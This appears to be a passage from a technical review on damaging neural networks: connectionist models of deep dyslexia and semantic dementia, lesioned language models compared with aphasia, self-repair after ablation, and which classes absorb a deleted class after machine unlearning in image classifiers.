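Some attractors are also stronger than others within one network. In their 1991 study, Plaut and Shallice used 20 concrete words with an average of 18.2 features each and 20 abstract words with an average of 4.7. After most kinds of damage, the network read the concrete words better, and its wrong answers tended to be more concrete than the right ones. Distance alone can't explain this, just as it can't explain why patients overuse familiar names. After severe damage within the meaning system, however, the network read the abstract words better.

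When Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of the food words correctly, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. In a second copy trained from different random starting weights, the same lesion no longer spared the food words. Which category survived in this case seems to have been an accident of training, so nobody could have predicted it from the meanings of the words.

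### Neighbours without attractors

Blanc, McAuley and Wiles questioned whether the settling matters in *Are Attractors Necessary in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1997). They used a feed-forward network, in which activity passes once from spelling through an intermediate layer to meaning. It has no loops, so the pattern can't settle into an attractor. They trained the network on the same 40 words, removed connections or added noise, and applied Hinton and Shallice's response rule.

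Visual, semantic and mixed errors again appeared more often than chance, wherever the damage was. Blanc and colleagues conclude that similar vectors for similar words, plus damage to the mapping between them, are enough to explain the pattern. Their one-page paper gives no error rates, so attractors may still affect how often a neighbour appears instead of an omission, as Plaut and Shallice's comparison suggests.

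A short calculation supports their conclusion. Suppose damage adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of the output, and the answer is whichever word is nearest in a straight line. For another word at distance $d$ from the right one to come out nearer, the noise has to carry the output past the halfway point between them. The probability of that is

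$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example above, "horse" is at distance 1 from "zebra" and "bus" is at distance $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the output ends up nearer to "horse" than to "zebra" 16% of the time, but nearer to "bus" than to "zebra" only 0.7% of the time. The calculation also shows why the exact substitute is harder to predict than the neighbourhood. If ten animals are all at distance 1 from "zebra", each is equally likely to overtake it, and distance can't say which one will.

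The objection matters for modern networks because most image classifiers and language models are feed-forward in this sense. A language model makes a new pass through its layers for each token, but it doesn't settle before choosing one. If neighbour errors depended on attractors, there would be little reason to expect them in such models. In their last step, however, these models do something close to comparing vectors. A typical classifier computes the logit for label $i$ as

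$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

where $h$ is the last internal representation, $w_i$ is a vector for the label and $b_i$ is a constant. Labels with similar vectors get similar scores, so when damage changes $h$, the label that overtakes the right one is often a similar one. The constant $b_i$ raises or lowers a label's score whatever the input is. That gives common labels a way to win even when they aren't the closest, much as familiar names do in patients.

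Degraded input can also make an undamaged network answer with a neighbour, so such an answer doesn't prove damage. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that people with no brain damage make both semantic and visual errors when reading degraded words. The type of network that Hinton and Shallice used also makes both, whether researchers degrade its input or lesion the network.

### A network that names objects

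Rogers and colleagues built a network for the naming tests in their 2004 study of semantic dementia. It has one group of units for what an object looks like and another for its name and what people say about it. Both exchange activity with a "semantic" layer between them. The network developed its own representations in this layer as it learned to get from appearance to name, from name to description, and so on.

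Rogers and colleagues' network learned 48 artificial objects, eight in each of six categories: birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. They made the animals share more features with one another than the artefacts did, because they had found this pattern when people listed the features of real things or drew them. Some objects had only a general name; three of the eight birds, for instance, were just called "bird".

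To imitate the disease, they removed a growing share of the connections at random, with 100 separate lesions at each of five severities. They then presented an object's visual features, let the network settle, and took the most active name as the network's answer if its activity was above 0.5. Otherwise, they counted an omission. They left out fruits and objects with only a general name.

With 10%, 20%, 25% and 35% of its connections removed, the network was about as accurate as the four groups of patients, from mildest to most severe. As in the patients, wrong names from the same domain peaked at intermediate damage, and names from the other domain were rare throughout. Both the network and the patients made more omissions for artefacts and gave more wrong names for animals.

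The researchers chose damage severities that matched the patients' accuracy, so only the error types count as evidence, and for those they claim a similar pattern, not the same percentages. Like the patient studies, they sorted errors only by type, so the results don't show how often the network answered with the nearest neighbour. They also didn't vary the objects' familiarity, which strongly affects which names patients keep.

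The fruits gave a clearer test of distance. In the descriptions that the network learned, fruits formed their own group, slightly closer to animals than to artefacts, but in appearance they were mixed in with the artefacts. The trained network combined descriptions and appearance, and put fruits in a separate cluster much closer to the artefacts. From this internal distance, the researchers correctly predicted that patients would struggle to sort pictures of fruit as living or man-made. The descriptions alone would have led to the opposite prediction, so it was worth measuring distances inside the network.

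### Why shared features outlast distinctive ones

The same network may explain why patients can still say "animal" long after they have lost "zebra". Each internal state of the semantic layer can be pictured as a point on a map, with similar objects close together. The network has learned to switch on "has eyes" anywhere in the large region that all the animals occupy, but "has stripes" and the name "zebra" only in a small area around the zebra. When damage moves the state a little, the state often leaves the small area but stays inside the large region.

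The loops then make the error worse. Once a zebra's stripes are missing, its remaining features are the same as a horse's. These features feed back into the semantic layer and push it towards the state for "horse", so the network may answer "horse". If the state has left the zebra's area but hasn't come close enough to any other animal's, no name reaches the threshold and the result is an omission.

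With heavier damage, the separate attractors for zebra, horse and other animals merge into one general attractor. The network can then produce only the features that most animals share. This state resembles the one it learned for the word "animal", so it sometimes produces that name when it can't produce a specific one. Wrong names are therefore most common at intermediate levels of damage, both in the network and in patients.

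### Noise and missing connections

Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, argue that removing connections can produce a different kind of error from adding noise to them, although the choice has made little difference in the cases so far. They began by comparing seven patients with semantic dementia and seven with herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that can destroy tissue in the temporal lobes. The two diseases damage much the same part of the brain, and the two groups understood words about equally well. On the longer of two naming tests, the encephalitis patients named 83% of artefacts but 61% of animals. The four dementia patients who took this test did about equally badly on both.

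The researchers trained a version of the 2004 network on 30 living things and 30 artefacts. Removing connections, which imitated semantic dementia, lowered naming accuracy equally for both. Adding random noise to the weights, which imitated encephalitis, harmed the naming of animals more. The researchers describe the first kind of damage as dimming the representations and the second as distorting them. A dimmed signal may be too weak to produce a specific name, so the network makes an omission or a superordinate error. A distorted signal is still strong but slightly wrong, so the network tends to name a similar object. Distortion affects animals more because their representations are closer together.

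The researchers had chosen noise because they expected it to produce the encephalitis pattern, so that match was weak evidence. They therefore tested further predictions on the patients. They correctly predicted that the encephalitis patients would make more coordinate errors, such as "dog" for a fox, and the dementia patients more omissions and superordinate errors. However, to match the groups for accuracy, they had to compare the four best dementia patients with the four worst encephalitis patients. They also correctly predicted that the disadvantage for animals would disappear for very specific names, because makes of car are packed as closely together as breeds of dog.

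If the same holds for other networks, how a method damages a network would help predict what kind of answer it gives instead. Methods that weaken a signal would tend to cause vague answers or none, while methods that scramble it would tend to cause confident wrong ones. But other researchers have had trouble reproducing the simulations behind this idea.

In *Semantic Cognition*, Guest and Cooper (2012) rebuilt the 2004 network from its published description. Their version named the objects correctly before damage. But when they removed between 10% and 70% of its connections, the most common error was a name from the wrong domain, such as a tool's name for an animal, an error patients almost never make. Moving the threshold for giving an answer didn't help. Guest and Cooper suggest that the original result may depend on the random starting weights or on details of the training procedure that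 the 2004 paper didn't report. All 100 lesions at each severity came from one trained network, so the study didn't measure how much the errors vary between trained networks. Guest and Cooper conclude that the patients' pattern can arise in such a network but doesn't have to.

In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (2020), Guest, Caso and Cooper used software that one of the original researchers had published, and trained 20 networks on each of two sets of 48 objects. With the first set, they reproduced the 2007 result, in which removing connections harmed animals and artefacts equally and noise harmed animals more. With the second set, which they generated from the 2004 recipe, removing connections harmed artefacts more. The two sets look much alike, except that the birds and mammals are slightly less similar to one another in the second.

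Guest and colleagues also doubt that removing connections lowers a network's overall activity. Roughly half of the weights in their trained networks were negative, so they inhibit other units, and random removal takes away about as much inhibition as excitation. These tests measured accuracy on animals and artefacts, so they don't directly contradict the finding about coordinate errors and omissions, but they show that a small change in the training data can alter the effect of a given kind of damage. In a different network, which produces sequences of routine actions, four of the five kinds of damage tested had the same effect.

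The evidence for neighbour errors is uneven. Damaged reading networks made them more often than chance in several designs and in work by two separate groups of researchers. The evidence that the decline of damaged networks closely resembles the course of semantic dementia is weaker, and in Guest and Cooper's network, damage could produce an answer well outside the neighbourhood.

### Random damage and targeted removal

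For most of these lesions, the researchers chose which layer to damage and how severely, but removed connections at random. Nobody tried to remove one word and keep the others, whereas unlearning targets the forget set and is meant to spare everything else. This difference affects what the simulations can predict in at least three ways.

Random damage to a network that has learned zebras and horses harms both concepts, so as the damage gets worse, the network becomes less able to answer "horse" for a zebra. A method that removes only "zebra" leaves the representation of a horse intact, so the network should still be able to answer "horse" however thorough the removal is. Other things being equal, successful targeted removal should therefore produce more coordinate errors, such as "horse" for "zebra", than the late stages of random damage do.

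Second, the network may keep learning after the damage. Encephalitis patients usually take naming tests long after the infection, when the brain has had time to recover. Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggest that their noisy network may resemble a damaged system that has since relearned a good deal, which would explain why it gives strong but wrong answers. A model that trains on a retain set during unlearning may also repair itself, and so give fluent substitutes where a lesioned network would give no answer, though none of these simulations tested that.

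The third difference is the direction of the change. Random noise has no preferred direction, so the nearest word, which takes the least noise to reach, wins most often. The calculation with "horse" and "bus" depends on this. Training changes the network in whatever direction lowers the error on its target. In the six-feature example, noise would rarely turn a zebra into a bus, but a developer could train the network to switch off the first four features and switch on the last two whenever it is shown a zebra. The network would then answer "bus" every time, although "horse" is still the nearest neighbour.

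## What happens when parts of a language model are disabled

The lesioned reading and naming networks had vocabularies of a few dozen words each. Researchers have since done the same kind of damage to language models with billions of weights and compared the results with aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose several "heads" bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part that processes each token by itself. Every part adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the logits for the next token.

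### Naming pictures with a damaged layer

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged the language model in LLaVA 1.6, a system that answers questions about images, and left its vision part intact. The language model has 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The researchers asked for one-word names for the 175 pictures in the Philadelphia Naming Test, a standard test for aphasia. The undamaged model gave the expected name for 158 pictures, so they used only those and scaled the results up to 175.

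Each setting combined one layer, a share of the units in that layer (10% to 100%) and an amount of noise. Every weight $w$ belonging to a chosen unit became

$$w' = w(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

with $\sigma$ between 1.1 and 2.0. This is heavy damage, since even the lowest noise level reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights. There were 4,000 settings, and the researchers ran each one with 50 random seeds, which changed the choice of units.

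The damaged models were compared with 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke. The table gives the average number of each type of response per patient, with an example of each for a picture of a butterfly.

| Response | Example | Average out of 175 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | "butterfly" | 82.7 |
| No response | silence, or a description | 38.4 |
| Formal error (similar sound) | "buttercup" | 20.3 |
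| Neologism (not a word) | "flitterfly" | 14.0 |
| Unrelated word | "table" | 10.7 |
| Semantic error | "moth" | 7.3 |
| Mixed error (similar sound and meaning) | "dragonfly" | 1.6 |

Semantic and mixed errors together make up just under 10% of all errors, while failures to respond make up more than 40%. In semantic dementia, coordinate errors alone made up 23.4%. A stroke can also disrupt the sounds of words, which would account for many of the formal errors and neologisms. Patients varied widely around the averages, with semantic errors ranging from 0 to 72.

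Yang and colleagues counted a category as a match if the model's number was close enough to the patient's. They based the tolerance on how much results normally varied between sessions among 156 other people who had taken the test twice. They found a damaged model that matched at least six of the seven categories for 97.8% of the patients, and one that matched all seven for 79.5%.

These rates depend heavily on the search, because the researchers picked the best of 200,000 damaged models for each patient afterwards. When they kept a patient's best setting but took the median result across its 50 seeds, the rates fell to 55.8% and 37.4%. Five settings drawn at random included a match on at least six categories for 34.9% of patients. The resemblance is real but much weaker than it appears from the original rates. A stricter test would be to choose the setting using half of a patient's answers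 and then predict the other half with it.

The study also matched only the number of errors of each type. If a patient calls a butterfly a "moth" and the model calls peas "corn", each has made one semantic error. A model could therefore match a patient in all seven categories without giving the same wrong words or failing on the same pictures.

### Whether the same pictures go wrong

The group addressed the second of these problems in a follow-up, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026). They calculated how often each picture led to each type of response, in the damaged model and in 88 patients. They split invented words into those that sound like the target and those that don't, which gave eight types. For six of them, the correlation between model and patients was 0.32 to 0.50, so the two shared roughly 10% to 25% of the variation between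 pictures. The other two types, formal errors and invented words that don't sound like the target, showed no reliable correlation. The researchers had predicted this because LLaVA has no stage that assembles a word from its sounds.

One proposed explanation for the correlations between patients and the model is that words compete, so a picture with many close neighbours in meaning is harder for both to name. This fits the finding that people with semantic dementia give wrong names more often for animals than for artefacts. But unfamiliar objects and rare words could also be harder for both, which would produce some of the same correlation.

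The follow-up still doesn't compare the wrong words. It drew on about 37 million naming attempts, so the data for a direct test of the neighbour hypothesis probably exist. The test would involve ranking each target's neighbours in the undamaged model, then counting how often the damaged model answered with the neighbour at each rank.

### Where semantic errors arise

In Yang and colleagues' first study, semantic errors came mainly from damage to layers 17 to 29, counting from 0 to 39. After damage to the first ten layers, the model mostly gave no answer, and heavy noise in the last dozen produced neologisms. Damage to layer 10 turned "tractor" into "Ideas", and damage to layer 23 turned it into "sassd". These boundaries are rough, since light damage to layer 4 also produced a semantic error, "corn" for peas. In the follow-up, the model most resembled patients after damage to layer 22, slightly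 past the middle.

The types of error also differed in how uncertain the model's output was. The follow-up measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, from 0 (one token has practically all of it) to 1 (all tokens are equally likely). The average was 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for semantic errors, 0.59 for unrelated words, 0.70 for no response and 0.83 for invented words unlike the target. The damaged model therefore gave a related word when a few candidates still stood out, and was more likely to give an unrelated word or no answer when damage had flattened the distribution further. This measure could help predict the kind of substitute, but only after someone has damaged the model and run it.

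In a study of text-only models, the semantic problems came from damage to earlier layers. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models with about one billion weights each. They set between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix to zero, choosing from a layer's four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices. Wrong words related in meaning to the right ones, unclear meaning and neologisms were most common after damage to the first half of the layers. Damage beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect.

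The two studies used different tasks and kinds of damage, so they don't support a single conclusion about depth. Roll and colleagues scored whole replies, and their "semantic" group includes neologisms, which Yang and colleagues counted separately and found mainly after damage to late layers. Roll and colleagues also found that feed-forward damage made replies vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to drift off topic, while attention damage more often affected fluency and the form of words. These differences were consistent across models but small, usually one or two percentage points for any one symptom.

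### How damaged models differ from patients

Roll and colleagues also asked whether damaged models have the same problems as patients. Their models answered 20 prompts that asked for connected text, comprehension or repetition. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each reply for symptoms that clinicians look for. It also marked 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech, with 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers.

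| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The model figures include some replies from undamaged models, which dilutes them, but not nearly enough to explain the difference between 0.3% and 22.2%. A person who can't find a word may pause, search and give up, while a language model goes on to write another token. Some of the loops occur because the researchers always took the most probable token, which makes repetition more likely.

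Symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. In a smaller set marked by speech therapists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three did in the model texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the description of a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and don't follow from damage to just any language system.

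Their results are compatible with the picture-naming study because Yang and colleagues searched for damage that would reproduce a particular patient's error counts, whereas Roll and colleagues described what damage usually does. The usual effect matters more for predicting what a model will do instead.

Two other studies damaged models to imitate particular types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, trained copies of two models on transcripts from one group or the other and noted which units contributed most to that training. They then disabled up to 2% of those units in the original models.

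Scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test fell as the damage increased, and by more than after random damage of the same size. When asked "How are you today?", one model without its Broca-linked units answered just "Yes". Another, without its Wernicke-linked units, answered "You are not an AI model." These answers look like the intended types of aphasia, but the main measure was a total score, which shows how severe the impairment was rather than what replaced the lost language.

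*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched the attention heads of 11 models and tested whether the type of damage carries over to new questions. The researchers switched off heads until a classifier labeled the model's story aphasic, then restored any that weren't needed for that label. The classifier had a separate category for a kind of garbled text that only machines produce. The search reached its target in 54 of 66 attempts. With 101 heads off, for example, Llama-2-13B-chat began the story of Cinderella with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

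When the models answered other prompts, their language was still damaged, but almost never in the intended way. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of error in only 1 of 184 answers. The type of error thus depended on both the damage and the prompt, so seeing it on one prompt is little help in predicting how the same damaged model will answer the next. The same may be true of the settings that Yang and colleagues selected for individual patients.

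The researchers also tried adding a direction to the internal activations of undamaged models. This direction was the average difference between activations when reading patients' transcripts and when reading healthy people's. This method carried over to new prompts much better, and the intended type appeared in 67 of 153 answers. A direction derived from many examples seems to capture something more general than a set of heads chosen for their effect on one answer.

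### When later layers make up for the loss

Roll and colleagues found that larger models need larger lesions to produce symptoms. In models with seven billion weights, disabling components in a single layer had little or no detectable effect. Yet when Yang and colleagues damaged the first layer of LLaVA, which has 13 billion weights, it named only 20.2% of pictures correctly on average. The kind of damage may explain much of this difference, since later layers may compensate better for a signal removed by zeroing than for one distorted by strong noise.

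Yang and colleagues compared noise with setting weights to zero on 81 patients. Noise matched all seven categories for 36.5% of the patients. Two nearly identical ways of setting weights to zero matched all seven for 26.5% and 6.7%. Because those two results differ so much, the comparison doesn't reliably show how much better noise is.

Later layers can also restore part of what a disabled layer contributed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the same layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit of the original answer.

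After a layer was disabled, a later attention layer often added more support for the answer than before, which the researchers called the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches parts off at random. This model was trained without dropout, so that can't be the general explanation.

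Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads in several families of models running on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they call the 0.3 difference self-repair. Self-repair occurred in many later layers but varied greatly from token to token, and disabling a head sometimes made the right token more likely.

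Rushing and Nanda found two causes of self-repair. First, a model divides the running total by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Disabling a head often makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. This offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as approximate. Second, a small number of neurons partly cancel the output of an earlier part. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3. No backup has switched on, although it looks as if something repaired the other 0.7. They thought self-repair as a whole was too irregular to have a single explanation.

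Even when the disabled part was important, another concept may not replace the original, because later layers can restore some of the lost support. For example, if "zebra" starts well ahead of "horse" and later layers restore 70% of the support it loses, the model may still output "zebra".

### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition of this kind explains much of what earlier studies called self-repair. Disabling a part gives only a before and an after, which can't distinguish a backup that switches on from an opponent that relaxes. So they changed the signal gradually, in four models with seven to nine billion weights from different families:

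1. They gave the models true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked whether each was true. They measured how far the logits for the correct verdict exceeded those for the wrong one.
2. In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that strongly supported the correct verdict. It carried 53% to 57% of the total effect.
3. They set the core's activity to several doses, written $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ it had its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ the value it takes for the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ the midpoint, which favours neither verdict.
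4. At each dose, they measured a later component's contribution. They replaced its activity with its value for the opposite statement, with that statement's core set to the mirrored dose, and recorded how much support the correct verdict lost.

A backup that switches on should do nothing until the core has lost enough of its signal, and then increase its contribution. An opponent that was active all along should change steadily with the dose, following a straight line:

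$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here, $E$ is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma, for instance, lowered support for the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model, but raised it by 3.9 as they pushed the core far towards the wrong verdict. The neuron could have opposed the core throughout, because opposing a core that favours the wrong verdict helps the correct one.

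The test also shows why ordinary ablation gives irregular results. If $m$ is the average of the core's activity on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its activity on the opposite statement minus its activity on the current one, then setting the core to any value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the core's activity is 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. Then $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -2$, so setting the activity to zero gives a dose of −3. This reverses the signal and triples its strength, although the researcher meant to remove it. Another pair of statements would receive a different dose, so the apparent repair would differ too.

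The evidence for this account is narrow. All four large models did the same true-or-false task, and the researchers had selected components whose outputs were visibly related to truth or falsity. The doses of ½ and −½ lie between doses they had already used, so another smooth curve might also fit. The straight line no longer held beyond −1. The researchers also tested GPT-2 Small on completing sentences with a person's name. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

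Other recent results suggest that opposition is only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten attention heads one by one from the small model Pythia-410M. The heads that had suppressed the answer gradually stopped doing so, as expected under the counterweight account, but backup heads also increased their contribution. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups didn't produce that increase, so the increase must depend at least partly on other paths through the model.

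Counterweights are easier to identify in advance than backups. A counterweight is active in the intact model, so researchers can measure its slope before disabling the part it opposes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by disabling the main heads and measuring how much more important each remaining head becomes. This score correlated positively with the amount of repair in 11 of 12 tests on new prompts, but computing it still requires disabling the main heads first.

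### From disabling parts to removal by training

Lesions can show which other answers a model would give when its first choice weakens. Nobody trained LLaVA to say "corn" for peas, so that answer must have come from what the model had already learned. But these lesions are no more selective than those in the small networks, because noise in layer 4 affects its answers about tractors as well as peas.

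Unlearning can also change the balance between a part and its counterweight. It could make "zebra" less likely by weakening the neurons that support the word or by strengthening those that oppose it. The outputs might look the same, but in the second case much of the support for "zebra" would remain, and disabling the opposing neurons could bring the answer back. The counterweight studies didn't test unlearned models, so how often this happens is unknown. Because unlearning can change this balance, the slopes in an intact model may not hold afterward.

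Further training may also change what the network does instead. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025) reports that a simple network reproduced the progression of errors in semantic dementia when it relearned after damage, and came to mistake less frequent objects for the most typical member of their category. Training on a retain set could likewise lead an unlearned model to substitute a common related concept that it wouldn't have substituted after a lesion alone.

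## Where an image classifier puts the examples of a deleted class

An image classifier that loses a class must still assign that class's images to one of the remaining classes, so the possible substitutes form a short, fixed list. A language model's substitutes are harder to count because it can reply in countless ways. Small classifiers also take little compute to train, so researchers can retrain one without the deleted class as a reference model and see how it labels images of that class.

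Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on this set without the automobiles. The network then classified most automobile images as trucks. When they repeated this for each of the other classes, the retrained networks also put most of the missing class's images into a few similar classes.

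### The closest classes take over

In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) show the same effect with a small network trained to tell apart four clouds of points, each centred on one corner of a square. They removed one class by suppressing the internal features that distinguish it from the others. The network then assigned that class's region to the closest classes, as did a network retrained without the class.

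They also removed cats from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The original network classified 8.0% of cat images as dogs, 3.1% as birds, 2.0% as frogs, 1.9% as deer, and less than 1% as each other wrong class. After the removal, the network classified cat images mainly as other animals, most often dogs, as did the retrained network. Dividing the cat images in proportion to the original mistakes would put about 45% of them in the dog class, so a classifier's mistakes before removal give a rough forecast.

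The most common substitute can have a much smaller share when there are more classes. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed the willow tree class from a network trained on it, the network classified 25% of the willow images as palm tree, 17% as forest and 14% as oak tree. All three classes show trees, but predicting palm tree for every willow image would still have been wrong 75% of the time.

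### Rescaling the remaining probabilities

The simplest forecast is the proportional rule from the example of "Ron" and "Hermione". If the original network gives class $y$ the probability $p(y)$ for an image of the removed class $r$, the forecast for every other class is

$$\tilde p(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(r)}$$

The ratios between the remaining classes stay the same, so the top answer is always the original network's favourite among them.

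Some removal methods produce this result by design. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe the crudest, which cuts the removed class's output unit off the network. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, retrain the whole network to match the rescaled probabilities on the removed images.

Here is an invented example for one photograph of an automobile. The last row anticipates the second forecast, which also uses similarity.

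| | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Rescaled | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rescaled and tilted | 0 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Rescaling keeps truck three times as likely as ship or cat. But that ratio comes from a network that trained on automobiles. Training lowered the truck logit on automobile images, and lowered it more when the network gave "truck" a higher probability. This probably weakened the resemblance between automobiles and trucks that the forecast relies on. A network that never trained on automobiles had no such correction, so wheels and windows can count fully towards "truck".

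Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared the rescaled probabilities with those of retrained networks for two deleted classes, automobiles and frogs. In both cases, the retrained network put much more of its probability on a few similar classes.

### Tilting towards similar classes

Their second forecast multiplies each rescaled probability by a factor that grows with similarity, then rescales again:

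$$q(y) = \frac{\tilde p(y)\,e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_{j \neq r} \tilde p(j)\,e^{\beta s_j}}$$

Here $s_y$ is the similarity between class $y$ and the removed class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. When $\beta = 0$, the formula reduces to the rescaled probabilities.

In the example, suppose the similarities to automobile are 0.3 for truck, 0.1 for ship and 0 for cat, and $\beta$ is 10. The factors are $e^3 \approx 20.1$, $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and 1. Multiplying them by the probabilities before the tilt, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, gives 12.05, 0.54 and 0.20. Dividing each by the total gives 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02. The tilt makes truck about 22 times as likely as ship, up from three times.

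The exponential form follows from requiring the distribution to change as little as possible. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues look for the distribution closest to the original that has a chosen average similarity to the removed class, $\sum_y q(y)s_y = c$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The solution always has the form above, with one value of $\beta$ for each possible $c$.

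The best $\beta$ gives the forecast the same average similarity as the retrained network's output. If the retrained network favours similar classes more than rescaling predicts, raising $\beta$ from zero brings the forecast steadily closer to the retrained network's output until $\beta$ reaches its best value. Beyond that, the forecast moves away again. Any tilt up to the best one therefore improves the forecast, and so does a slightly stronger one. But finding the best $\beta$ exactly requires the retrained network, which the forecast is meant to replace.

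Plain rescaling looked better in an earlier experiment. Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 small networks on all of CIFAR-10 and another 100 without airplanes. They adjusted the first group to give exactly the rescaled probabilities, and its average predictions for airplane images matched those of the retrained group well. Their networks were about 69% accurate, compared with about 95% for ResNet-18. Perhaps a weaker network still confuses classes in a more natural way, leaving less for a tilt to correct. The averages may also hide differences on individual images.

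### Reading the nearest class's score

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned the pull of the nearest class into a test of whether a network has ever trained on the removed class. For automobiles, it works like this:

1. Retrain a few networks without automobiles. They used three.
2. For each remaining class, train a simple classifier to separate its images from those of the other remaining classes, using only that class's logit. The truck classifier, for instance, sees only how high the truck logit is.
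3. Give these classifiers the logits for automobile images and count how many automobiles pass as each class. The class with the highest count, averaged over the retrained networks, is the nearest class.
4. Do the same for the unlearned network with the nearest class only, and compare the two percentages.

The table shows the share of removed images that the network classified as the nearest class. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. Fine-tuning continues training on the remaining classes. Random relabelling gives each removed image a wrong label and trains the network on those labels. SalUn does the same but updates only the weights that seem most important for the removed class. The last column shows results for the researchers' own method, which trains the network towards the tilted forecast on the removed images.

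| Removed class and nearest class | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Random relabelling | SalUn | Tilted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST: 8 and 3 | 74.6% | 58.7% | 46.1% | 7.4% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10: automobile and truck | 90.1% | 76.7% | 35.2% | 6.5% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100: beaver and shrew | 74.9% | 56.8% | 11.1% | 6.5% | 71.4% |

On all three image sets, fine-tuning came closer to retraining than the other nine earlier methods in the comparison. Fine-tuning doesn't give the automobiles a new label, so the network may tend to classify them as the class they most resemble.

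The test also works for someone without the original training data. In another experiment, the researchers trained the original network on one part of CIFAR-10 and a single retrained network on the other. The retrained network classified 83.1% of the automobiles as trucks, compared with 86.1% for the tilted network and 2.1% for SalUn.

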